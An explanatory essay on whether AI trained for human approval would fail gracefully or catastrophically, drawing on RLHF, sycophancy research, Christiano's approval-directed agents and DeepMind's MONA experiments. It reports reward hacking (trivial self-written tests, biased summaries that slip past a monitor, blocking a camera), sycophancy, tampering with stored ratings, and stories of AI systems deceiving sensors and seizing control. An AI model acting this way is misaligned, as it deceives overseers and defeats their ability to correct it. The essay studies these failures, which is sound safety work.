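# Whether an AI that optimizes for human approval would fail gracefully or catastrophically

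## What optimizing for approval means, and what counts as graceful failure

An approval-optimizing AI chooses the actions it expects people to judge most favorably. Developers already train AI systems on human ratings, which could produce a system that pursues high ratings instead of what the raters hoped to encourage. Approval is also an imperfect guide to people's interests, since a patient may well prefer a comforting diagnosis to an accurate one. Researchers disagree about what would happen if such a system became far more capable than the people who rate it. Some expect mild errors that people could spot and fix. Others expect people to gradually lose control over society's direction, or expect the AI to seize control of whatever produces the approval.

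Suppose a city uses an AI to advise it on public safety. The AI recommends where to send patrols, which streets to light and what to publish about crime, and residents rate its work.

### Training on human ratings

The usual way to optimize a language model for human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers take a language model that can only continue text and train it on good examples until it answers questions. Next, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

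The reward model gives each answer a number, r. In its most common form, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B): a difference of zero means even odds, and a large positive difference means near certainty. The last step then maximizes the average r, minus a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to that problem. The trained model gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

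π₀(y) × exp(β · r(y)),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before this step and β measures how hard the training pushes toward reward.

Suppose the city's residents wrongly believe that a certain street is safe, and before training the adviser agrees with them one time in five. Raters like agreement, so agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. The formula then gives a trained adviser that agrees about 40% of the time with β at 1 and about 83% with β at 3, so a mild preference among raters can become the adviser's usual behavior. Shapira and colleagues proved the general result for gentle training: agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under harder training, the averages are no longer enough to predict the result, because a few answers with extreme scores can dominate. The effect nearly vanishes when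 the original model almost always gives the same verdict whatever the user believes.

Human ratings are only part of how developers train current models. Lambert describes a growing share of training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and he also notes that many newer teams replace human preference data with feedback from other AI systems. So a model trained partly on human ratings need not end up with approval as its goal.

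### Why a rating can differ from an informed judgment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities: what people truly want from the system (such as a correct program), the rating a person gives in limited time, and the automatic score that imitates such ratings during training. The last two are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about. In the experiments, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The models were small and the evaluators hurried, so the figures are a poor guide to today's systems. But the results show that ordinary training can widen the gap between approval and correctness even when no one is trying to produce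 a deceptive model.

Raters can misjudge a system because they are in a hurry, but also because they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about raters with this partial view. It compares a system that is the best possible at earning their ratings, but not at the real task, with one that is best at the task but not at earning ratings. Relative to the one that is best at the task, the system that earns the highest ratings must make people overestimate it more, give up real performance to show people good work they would otherwise have missed, or both. A city adviser could make people overestimate it by leaving burglaries out of its reports. It could give up performance for visibility by moving patrols from the alleys where crime happens to the squares where residents will see them.

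Raters can also predict badly even when they see everything there is to see. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with a chatbot's help for products whose features they could not inspect. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback got 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 afterward, with a regret rate of 64%. A chatbot trained on feedback given after a simulation of the outcome got a similar first rating, 3.69, but its second rating was 3.71 and its regret rate was 23%. The shoppers and their regrets were real, but a language model stood in for the human raters during training, which weakens the result as evidence about real feedback.

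Lambert calls the general problem over-optimization and considers it unavoidable with a learned reward. He distinguishes it from memorizing the training examples, because an over-optimized model also gets better scores on new examples, even though the score was never quite the right thing to optimize.

### Four things an AI might optimize

"Approval" is vague enough to cover at least four different targets.

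The most modest target is the overseer's considered rating of a single action, where the overseer is the person or group whose judgment the AI answers to. The city's adviser predicts how residents would rate each possible recommendation after thinking it over, and makes the one with the highest predicted rating. It gets no credit for a recommendation's effect on later ratings. If residents would reject a plan to hide burglary figures on reflection, the adviser does not propose it, even if hiding them would raise next year's ratings. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano designed the approval-directed agent in 2014 to aim at this target.

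An AI might instead pursue the score recorded for the current episode, meaning the stretch of activity over which training scores its behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats this as the classic case of a reward-seeker, an AI that wants a high training score for its own sake. The difference from the single-action target shows in the sum that basic reinforcement learning uses to strengthen or weaken an action taken at time t:

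Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is zero, an action gets credit only for its own rating. Language-model training commonly gives one reward at the end of an episode and credits every action with it, so the length of the episode matters a great deal. An adviser that gets a single score in December has a reason to discourage crime reports in March, while one scored after each recommendation has little opportunity for this kind of strategy. Redwood Research makes the same point about seizing power, which takes many steps and so could be rewarded only within a long episode.

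The third target is satisfaction measured across society over years. There may be no single AI to blame for a failure here, because the police, the mayor's office and private security firms could each use AI to improve the same published figures. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well. A city can improve the reported figures for a long time without preventing crime or helping people live well.

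Finally, an AI might want the score itself, however it comes about. The rating channel runs from the streets to the recorded rating and consists of sensors, crime reports, residents' beliefs and the stored number. An adviser could interfere at any point along it, most directly by writing top marks into the database. Redwood Research expects that a reward-seeker focused on the number that training actually uses would overwrite that number if a bug allowed it, even if its work had visibly failed. Unlike the other targets, this one doesn't concern people at all. An adviser that wants a five in the database doesn't need residents, whereas one that wants residents to feel satisfied does. The latter has a human-concerning goal, which is a goal whose object is people or their states, however distorted.

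As long as episodes are short and the database is secure, advisers with any of these aims may make the same recommendations and get the same ratings.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) explains this difficulty with a story. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune, and make the decisions a parent would. The child can use an interview or a work trial to choose, but has no résumés or references. Some applicants are saints, who want to serve the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who have their own plans for the money.

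In the analogy, the child stands for people training a powerful model, and hiring stands for a training process that selects on outward behavior. The child can ask applicants to explain their strategies, but cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. If the child hires whoever decides most as the child would, the company will be run on an eight-year-old's judgment. If the child instead holds a long trial period and gives the job to whoever leaves the child happiest, the sycophant has an advantage, and a schemer can pass by behaving well until the trial ends.

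In the city example, a saint would tell residents that burglaries are up and recommend repairs they would rather not pay for. A sycophant would keep the ratings high by any means that worked; Cotra suggests that such models might lie, cover up bad news and even edit the cameras or sensors that people rely on. A schemer would give excellent advice until it ran the emergency dispatch system and no longer needed anyone's good opinion. Only the sycophant optimizes for approval in any lasting sense, and Cotra's description leaves open which of the four targets it has. In a comment under the essay, she said that she pictured sycophancy as a fault in what training rewards. The schemer's fault is that training has given it a goal that was only temporarily compatible with high scores.

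Cotra thinks it is unclear whether marking down a sycophant when people catch it would turn it into a saint or teach it to hide its sycophancy better. She also reports the optimists' complaint that her framing is too anthropomorphic, since advanced models may turn out to be more like tools than like job applicants. One reader objected that a saint with a slightly wrong idea of people's interests might be dangerous too. That objection matters here because it concerns how much harm a small error can do.

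### Graceful and catastrophic failure

A failure is graceful if its harm is proportional to the error that caused it, and if people can notice and undo the failure.

Proportion concerns how large the damage is relative to the mistake that caused it. If residents care a little too much about graffiti, and the adviser therefore spends a little too much on cleaning walls, the harm matches the mistake. Suppose instead that the survey counts only the people who reply, and the adviser finds that the easiest way to raise the average is to stop unhappy districts from replying. The harm is then much larger than the mistake, because a clerical oversight has left part of the city without a say.

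A failure is noticeable only if people have some source of information that the adviser does not shape. Hospital admissions and insurance claims could reveal a rise in violence that the official reports omit, provided that someone looks at them and the adviser does not manage those records too. A failure is reversible if people who have noticed it can still act. A city that has kept its own dispatchers can dismiss the adviser at once, but one that let them go ten years ago may be unable to do without the adviser, even if it knows exactly what is wrong.

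A catastrophic failure ends in mass death or a permanent loss of human control. People could lose control through takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, or through another form of lock-in, a state of affairs that people can no longer change. Many failures are neither graceful nor catastrophic. If a city demolishes an old quarter on bad advice, nobody can restore it, but the residents still govern the city.

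None of the three tests mentions speed, and it is easy to assume that a slow failure must be a forgiving one. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed. Tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was off. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The failure was sudden, it reached a vast number of people, and the company could repair it because it still had the old model and full control over which one ran. (The rollback could not, of course, take back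 whatever users had already done on the model's encouragement.)

Cotra's heir, by contrast, may see nothing dramatic happen between the hiring and adulthood, yet by the time the heir understands the mistake, both the money and the power to correct it may be gone. Christiano describes a whole society in a similar position, where there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. A slow failure gives people more time, but that helps only if they learn something in that time and can still act on it.

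### The positions

The hopeful position begins with Christiano's argument that an approval-directed agent with a careless overseer would do mediocre work, which the overseer would notice and correct. His later account of slow failure supports a more pessimistic view, in which institutions pursue measures of satisfaction until people can no longer redirect them. Defenders of goals that concern humans reply that an AI that needs people's approval has reasons to keep them alive, and perhaps also informed and able to change course. The opposing argument is that a capable enough approval-seeker would take over to make its approval certain. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) partly supports both sides of this last dispute. It describes AIs that seek high scores as often taking little to satisfy and probably being noticeable at first, but warns that with enough capability,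 force could become the most reliable way for them to secure even a modest goal.

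## Why approval-directed agents were expected to fail gracefully

The expectation that approval-directed agents would fail gracefully began as a thought experiment. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano describes an approval-directed agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Hugh doesn't need to rate anything if Arthur can predict well enough the ratings Hugh would give after careful thought.

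### Rating an action and collecting ratings

Write H(a) for the rating Hugh would give action a after long thought. Arthur takes the action with the largest value of

E[H(a)],

where E means the average over everything Arthur is uncertain about. An agent that wanted as many good ratings as possible would follow a different rule. If Rₜ is the rating it receives at time t, it would take the action with the largest value of

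E[Rₜ + Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … | a],

which is the total it expects to receive from now on if it does a.

Suppose the city's adviser must either publish bad burglary figures or hide them. On reflection, residents would rate publishing at 0.8 and hiding at 0.1. Over the next year, though, they would rate the adviser at 0.5 each month if they knew about the burglaries and 0.9 if they didn't. Under Arthur's rule, the adviser compares 0.8 with 0.1 and publishes the figures. Under the other rule, the adviser compares the year's total ratings, 6 for publishing and 10.8 for hiding, and hides them.

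Later ratings depend on what residents know, what mood they are in and whether anyone has tampered with the count. An agent that adds up those ratings has a reason to influence all three. Arthur's rule contains no later ratings, so it gives him no such reason. Hugh is supposed to rate an action more highly if he expects it to turn out better, so Arthur can still act with the future in mind, but he relies on Hugh's foresight to do so.

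### The lesser of two abilities

The drawback is that the less capable of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of the decision, since Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Christiano answered that Hugh's judgment is hypothetical, so it can take far longer than a real decision would allow and can draw on computers, assistants and even hindsight. He added that Hugh can judge smaller choices than a chess move, such as which line of play a program should examine next. If Hugh judged billions of those choices well, the program could play much better than he does. He also argued that the overseer can improve, as Arthur helps Hugh become a better judge or itself oversees a more powerful successor. This last idea works only if the early overseers can recognize a real improvement.

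### The apathetic overseer

Suppose Hugh is apathetic and barely looks at the actions he rates. If developers had used those careless judgments to define an AI's goal, the AI would pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with all its skill. It would also have a reason to hide the distortion, because Hugh would correct it if he knew. Arthur, by contrast, would only do the sort of thing that an inattentive Hugh approves. Christiano says it would behave "lackadaisically", and Hugh would soon notice unless he had deliberately approved of concealing the problem.

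Christiano expected many other mistakes to end the same way. Arthur might have a poor model of Hugh, or the developers might describe the rating process badly. If Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence would go unused until trial and error fixed the problem.

He made a related argument about lock-in, which is that an AI with the wrong goal, a bad decision rule or bad starting beliefs may never correct the mistake on its own. Arthur begins with very few such commitments. If Hugh wants it to look for flaws in its own design, it will, and it will change its way of reasoning or even its overseer if Hugh approves. This flexibility is also a risk, because the apathetic Hugh might approve a replacement overseer as carelessly as he approves everything else, and his own opinion would then no longer count.

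*Approval directed agents* also contains an example in which a small mistake by the overseer does disproportionate harm, although Christiano used it for another purpose. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. Hugh rates the action that is actually best 1 and everything else 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gave −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge and 0.9 for needless caution, crossing would score about −9 and Arthur would turn back. Hugh's mistake in the first case is his rating scale, not his values, and it would lead Arthur to cross every such bridge even though, on average, one in a hundred would collapse.

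### Actions that only look good

A more basic difficulty is that Hugh can be wrong about what he approves. Imagine building Arthur in the most literal way, with a simulated Hugh who reads a description of each possible action and turns a dial to show his approval. Suppose that one description in a million would fool him completely. If Arthur considers ten options, it will almost never find one of these, but if it considers a billion, it will find about a thousand, and they will rank near the top because Hugh is fooled into rating them highly. This undercuts Christiano's claim that extra intelligence in Arthur would merely go to waste, because a more thorough search makes it more likely that the winning action is one Hugh has misjudged.

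Christiano replies in part that Arthur searches over single actions, not whole sequences. Suppose the adviser could manipulate residents only through a ten-year campaign. If it submitted the campaign as a single proposal, a persuasive enough description could win approval for all of it, but if it submitted one week's work at a time, each week would have to look good on its own. The strength of this reply depends on what counts as one action, as IssaRice points out in *Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page that collects objections and Christiano's answers. Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as helping the user stay in control as one action. Even a narrow action, such as sending one well-written message, may mislead someone.

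His other remedy is to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. To predict Hugh's rating, Arthur has to decide what to calculate, which options to examine and when to stop. If it made those choices to get the highest predicted rating, it might well discover descriptions that fool Hugh. Instead, it could make each choice by considering what Hugh would want it to do. Hugh wouldn't want it to look for errors in his judgment, so it wouldn't look for them.

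This idea is attractive but difficult to turn into a program. Arthur has to calculate what Hugh would approve of, and if every step of that calculation also needed approval, it would never end. Christiano answers that the lowest-level steps follow fixed instructions or simple rules of thumb, as in any program, and that Hugh's approval governs how developers choose and refine those rules. One critic quoted by IssaRice replied that Arthur still picks the highest-scoring action, and that nobody had written down the mathematics that would replace this. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed parts.

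### The wrong overseer

The developers could also accidentally make Arthur answer to another intelligent overseer instead of Hugh. If that overseer had plans of its own, it would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise he would notice and fix the mistake. Arthur would then be deceptive in the way the design was supposed to prevent.

Christiano thought this unlikely, since a botched description of Hugh will probably describe nothing intelligent. He was less comfortable with a version in which Arthur learns what approval means from examples that Hugh types in, sometimes after Arthur has acted. Someone else might enter false ratings, and if Arthur predicts them, it will act on them before they arrive. In the worst case, this change in behavior gives the intruder the chance to enter them. He called this version promising but would not have used it where the stakes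 were high. It is also the closest version to how developers train AI systems now.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano later made a stronger claim about robustness. He argued that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Even if it were wrong in many ways about what they want, it could still infer that it should ask them what to do and not manipulate them, and they could then correct its other mistakes.

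Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed, arguing that a system that learns to predict human approval might come to predict approval for whatever maximizes a certain quantity. If that quantity were slightly wrong, the system could predict approval for a plan that killed everyone. Christiano replied that this prediction would be comically bad and should be easy to recognize as such. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy in which a person can see into ten barrels but an AI can't. The person reports red balls in each of the first nine, so the AI predicts red for the tenth, which holds white ones. The mistake is glaring to the person, but the AI's guess was sensible given its evidence.

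Current language models support Christiano's position on this point, because they easily predict that people object to being killed. But Yudkowsky had a second argument that doesn't depend on a mistaken prediction. A powerful search could find a proposal that would kill Hugh but that he would accept because he didn't understand it. Arthur would have predicted his approval accurately, so better prediction wouldn't help. This is the problem of the misleading description again, with higher stakes. Yudkowsky also doubted that experiments could settle the disagreement in time, since weak systems might behave well whoever was right.

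### A modern test

The argument stayed mostly theoretical for about a decade. Then Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a close relative of Christiano's proposal into a training method in *MONA* (2025) and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. The method was meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system uses earlier steps to set up later ones and so gets a high reward for something its designers wouldn't want.

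MONA drops the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would credit to an action and puts a judgment in their place. In situation s, it trains the system to choose the action a with the largest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make that estimate without watching what the action leads to.

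Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a system choosing an action an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) gives it an incentive to control only the present situation and rewards. A system trained with MONA can still gain by making the overseer think too well of its current action, but not by preparing a deception that will be rewarded later.

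"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" tests the method in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Although both models received the same step-by-step ratings, the MONA model earned less measured reward than the ordinarily trained one and did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

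The second setting involved loan applications from invented English and Welsh applicants. The model first summarized each application without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor checked the summaries for violations. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an honest model could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training beat that limit and almost never set off the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance collapsed. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

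The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box and stopped. MONA also worked when the agent began by cheating every time, which is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't just keep it from discovering the trick.

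These tests are deliberately simple. Two last only two steps, and the researchers built all three so that a system trained the ordinary way would have something to exploit. They show that the difference between the two rules at the start of this section affects how trained systems behave, even when the overseer can't detect the cheating.

### What the overseer may look at

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers stopped scoring a summary by the overseer's opinion and instead scored it by the outcome when a frozen copy of the model used it to make the loan decision. The model being trained soon learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible overseers. The safest overseer approves a step only if they could finish the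 task from there themselves. The overseer at the other end waits for the final result and scores every step by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

This complicates Christiano's suggestion that Hugh could use hindsight, and it conflicts with the shopping experiment in the previous section, where a chatbot trained on feedback about simulated outcomes left buyers with far fewer regrets. Both results can be right, because hindsight helps a rater who predicted badly but also rewards the system for outcomes that look good. A capable system may be able to produce those without producing good ones. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to have the overseer judge actions by their expected results and to rely on other methods for the errors that remain.

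Their choice reduces performance in the way Christiano predicted. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert observers and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. The limit is somewhat looser than "the lesser of two abilities" suggests, because people can often recognize a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, a system that perfectly optimizes the MONA objective does at least as well as that expert and possibly better. Still, the researchers advised developers in 2025 not to use the method yet, reasoning that people could catch and fix most reward hacking in the systems of the time.

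The experiments also bear on the apathetic Hugh. In Camera Dropbox, agents without any approval signal needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but they avoided cheating better than agents with a very noisy signal. An overseer who expresses no opinion may therefore be safer than one who expresses opinions at random. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer with simple models trained to recognize good and bad behavior from examples. In the original data, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA agents with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

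That looks a lot like the lackadaisical agent of 2014, but it also looks like an agent that had barely learned anything. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, and with more training it might have become either competent or dishonest.

### Whether ordinary training meets the conditions

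The graceful result holds only if each action earns credit solely for the overseer's opinion of that action, formed before the overseer sees the consequences. Ordinary RLHF on single chatbot replies comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the model gets no credit for what the user thinks a month later. Training on long tasks with one score at the end is much further from meeting them, because that score also rewards steps that only made the final check easier to pass, like the trivial tests in the programming experiment.

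The overseer must also understand each action well enough to judge it. Christiano imagined giving Hugh a few hours per decision, whereas the evaluators in the RLHF experiments described earlier had only minutes. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that developers make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but they admit that nobody knows how severe a restriction this would be for a system far more capable than people. Even a single chatbot reply is large enough to flatter or mislead. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, the most familiar fault of systems trained on approval, because a flattering reply earns its approval in a single step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes that short-sighted training with approval greatly narrows the opportunities for gaming the reward, but that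 a highly powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

Finally, the trained system has to follow Arthur's rule in situations that training never covered. MONA removes a reason to plan deceptions across many steps, but a model could still plan them for reasons it picked up elsewhere. Whether training produces short or long horizons is a separate dispute. In 2014 Christiano doubted that anyone could get an approval-directed agent from a search that judged candidates only by their outward behavior. He wrote that a system that maximizes reported approval in every test might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution did not make people reliably maximize their own reproduction. That reason is hard to dismiss because developers now build their systems with much the same kind of search. Christiano later came to think that such a search could probably work, though he still counted it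 as a problem to solve.

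## The case that proxies would slowly displace human interests

People could lose control of their society's direction even if no AI tried to take it. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that companies, police forces and governments could together cause this, because AI would make them much better at improving whatever they can measure.

### Easy goals and hard goals

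A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever would win his vote. Trial and error is of little use for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the answer depends on whether her victory would help create the society he wants, and no quick test can reveal that. The helper has to understand the question and have reasons to expect the help to work.

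Christiano draws the same contrast between other goals. It is easier to measure whether people feel less uncertain than whether they know more, and easier to measure their wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions already favor the goals that are easier to measure. Machine learning would increase this imbalance because it can test a huge number of strategies against any measure that gives quick feedback.

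At first the measures would work fairly well. A company usually makes money by selling something people want, and police can reduce complaints by preventing crime. But there are other ways to make money or reduce complaints, and a stronger search finds more of them. Christiano expects companies would eventually profit mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police would hide their failures and suppress complaints. Advisers would be skilled at convincing investors who wanted to do some good that their money had done so, whether or not it had.

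### Repairs that need their own measures

People would catch the early cases. If the city's adviser reduced reported burglaries by making the report form longer, the city could shorten the form and start counting insurance claims as well. Christiano thinks that better measures and bans on particular abuses would contain such problems for a while.

Once the economy becomes too complicated for people to find the next repair themselves, they would give that job to AI systems too. Training those systems by trial and error requires a measure of how well the repairs are going. The city might count the scandals that reach the council each year, but that number goes down if officials commit fewer abuses or if they hide them better. Another layer of inspection would need its own measure. In the end, millions of systems with simple goals would work against any large reform, because reform would lower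 their scores.

People might never agree that things had gone wrong, since for some time they really would be getting richer. The loss of control would look like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying, and thoughtful people could argue that the AI systems' goals were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Popular movements might sense the trouble but push for the wrong changes. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily, while the others looked prosperous, partly because the appearance of prosperity is easy to measure.

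One commenter objected that the story assumes human reasoning gets no stronger, although people could use capable AI to improve it. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He was describing what failure would look like if they didn't, and he thought that even then the systems would probably avoid killing people for a long time. The slow phase might look brief to an outsider, perhaps a few years. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, doubted that such a halfway state could last.

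### What happens to a good that nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the simplest version of this problem, in which one AI pursues one fixed measure. In its model, people value several features of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one feature means less of another. The designers can list only some of the features, and the AI maximizes a score based on those.

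If the world settles into a final state, every unlisted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If an unlisted feature were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to increase a listed feature. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

This needn't be a disaster, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The main theorem concerns cases where it isn't. Write U(s) for the true value of a state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the requirement that the state is affordable. Suppose that for every level of value u, the set of states with

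C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or bad. Then for any level of welfare, however low, the AI will eventually bring people down to it or below it, provided that an unlisted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of listed features and whatever method the AI uses to raise its score. Without compactness, the guarantee of harm disappears. The usual reason for the condition to hold is diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before.

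Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but they can measure advertising revenue far more easily than community well-being. When the AI optimizes any two of the four, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

### A budget with one measured good

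A small calculation shows how much depends on the neglected good. Suppose the city has a budget of 100. It spends m on things that raise residents' ratings at once, such as visible patrols, and u on things whose value never shows up in the ratings, such as patient work with troubled teenagers. Let true welfare be

W = √m + √u,

so that both goods have diminishing returns. An even split gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

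Then AI makes the city richer and the budget grows to 150. If the adviser shifts spending until the split is 135 to 15, welfare rises to 15.5. Residents are better off than before, although an even split would have given them 17.3. If the adviser continues until the split is 149 to 1, welfare falls to 13.2. It drops below its original level once u falls below about 4.3, but residents who watch only the ratings still see steady progress because the measured good has risen at every step.

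Even so, the damage has a limit, since welfare is still 12.2 with nothing left for u. If the budget grew past 200, residents would be better off than at the start even if the city spent all of it on patrols, because enough of one good can replace the other.

That changes if logarithms replace the square roots:

W = ln m + ln u.

| Budget | m | u | Welfare with square roots | Welfare with logarithms |
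|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 150 | 135 | 15 | 15.5 | 7.6 |
| 150 | 149 | 1 | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 149.99 | 0.01 | 12.3 | 0.4 |

Each time u halves, m has to double to keep welfare the same. As u approaches zero, ln u falls without limit, but ln m can never exceed the logarithm of the budget, so no budget can make up for losing u entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with the example of King Midas, who could not replace food with any amount of gold.

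The harm from slow displacement depends partly on whether people neglect something replaceable or something essential. Leisure or variety may be replaceable up to a point. The ability to change course is harder to replace, because people need it to recover anything else they have neglected.

### Changing the measure in time

At a split of 135 to 15, with square roots, an extra unit spent on u is worth about three times as much as an extra unit spent on m. A city that could see this would make u the adviser's target until the two values were closer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people keep redirecting the AI toward the features where an extra unit currently adds the most value, each step leaves them better off until those values even out. If the AI can also hold unlisted features constant, the right sequence of targets leads to the best feasible state.

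These guarantees depend on several conditions. The AI must not waste resources, so it may reduce a feature left out of the score only to increase one that is in it. (If it might destroy a great deal for a trivial gain, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.) It must not change the world too quickly for people's reviews to keep up. People must be able to see both the features in the score and those they left out, and the AI must not interfere when they change its target.

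Christiano's story describes a society where these conditions stop holding. The theorem therefore supports him only in part, because it shows that a fixed measure becomes dangerous when optimized hard enough but leaves open whether people could keep revising it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with work on another remedy, limiting how hard an AI optimizes. In the square-root example, an adviser that stopped at 135 would have left the city better off.

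### Judging by results

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes in more detail how people might lose sight of what they were giving up. In the story, AI systems begin to run factories, investment funds and military procurement. Before long, people can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results, such as whether the product sells or whether a city survives a war game. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues more generally that the less people understand a field, the more they have to train AI on outcomes and rely on other AI systems to catch bad behavior. He doesn't consider this bad in itself, and expects it even in futures that go well.

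In the story, people fix the early failures. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, so developers start penalizing advice that later turns out to be fraudulent. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, so developers train on the corrected audits. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything look fine, so the military adds satellites.

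These repairs are all sensible, but they also reward the systems for how things will look further in the future, which is the incentive that MONA removes.

Together the repairs create a vast system that ensures nobody ever reports a problem. People still train AI watchdogs to warn them, but those rewarded for finding alarming stories always find one, while other AI auditors always report that everything is fine. People can no longer tell real warnings from false ones, and they grow numb to both. Eventually AI systems disable or deceive the sensors, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

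That ending is as abrupt as any takeover, so predictions of slow displacement and of takeover can both be right. In this version, years of reasonable decisions leave people unable to prevent the takeover or even foresee it.

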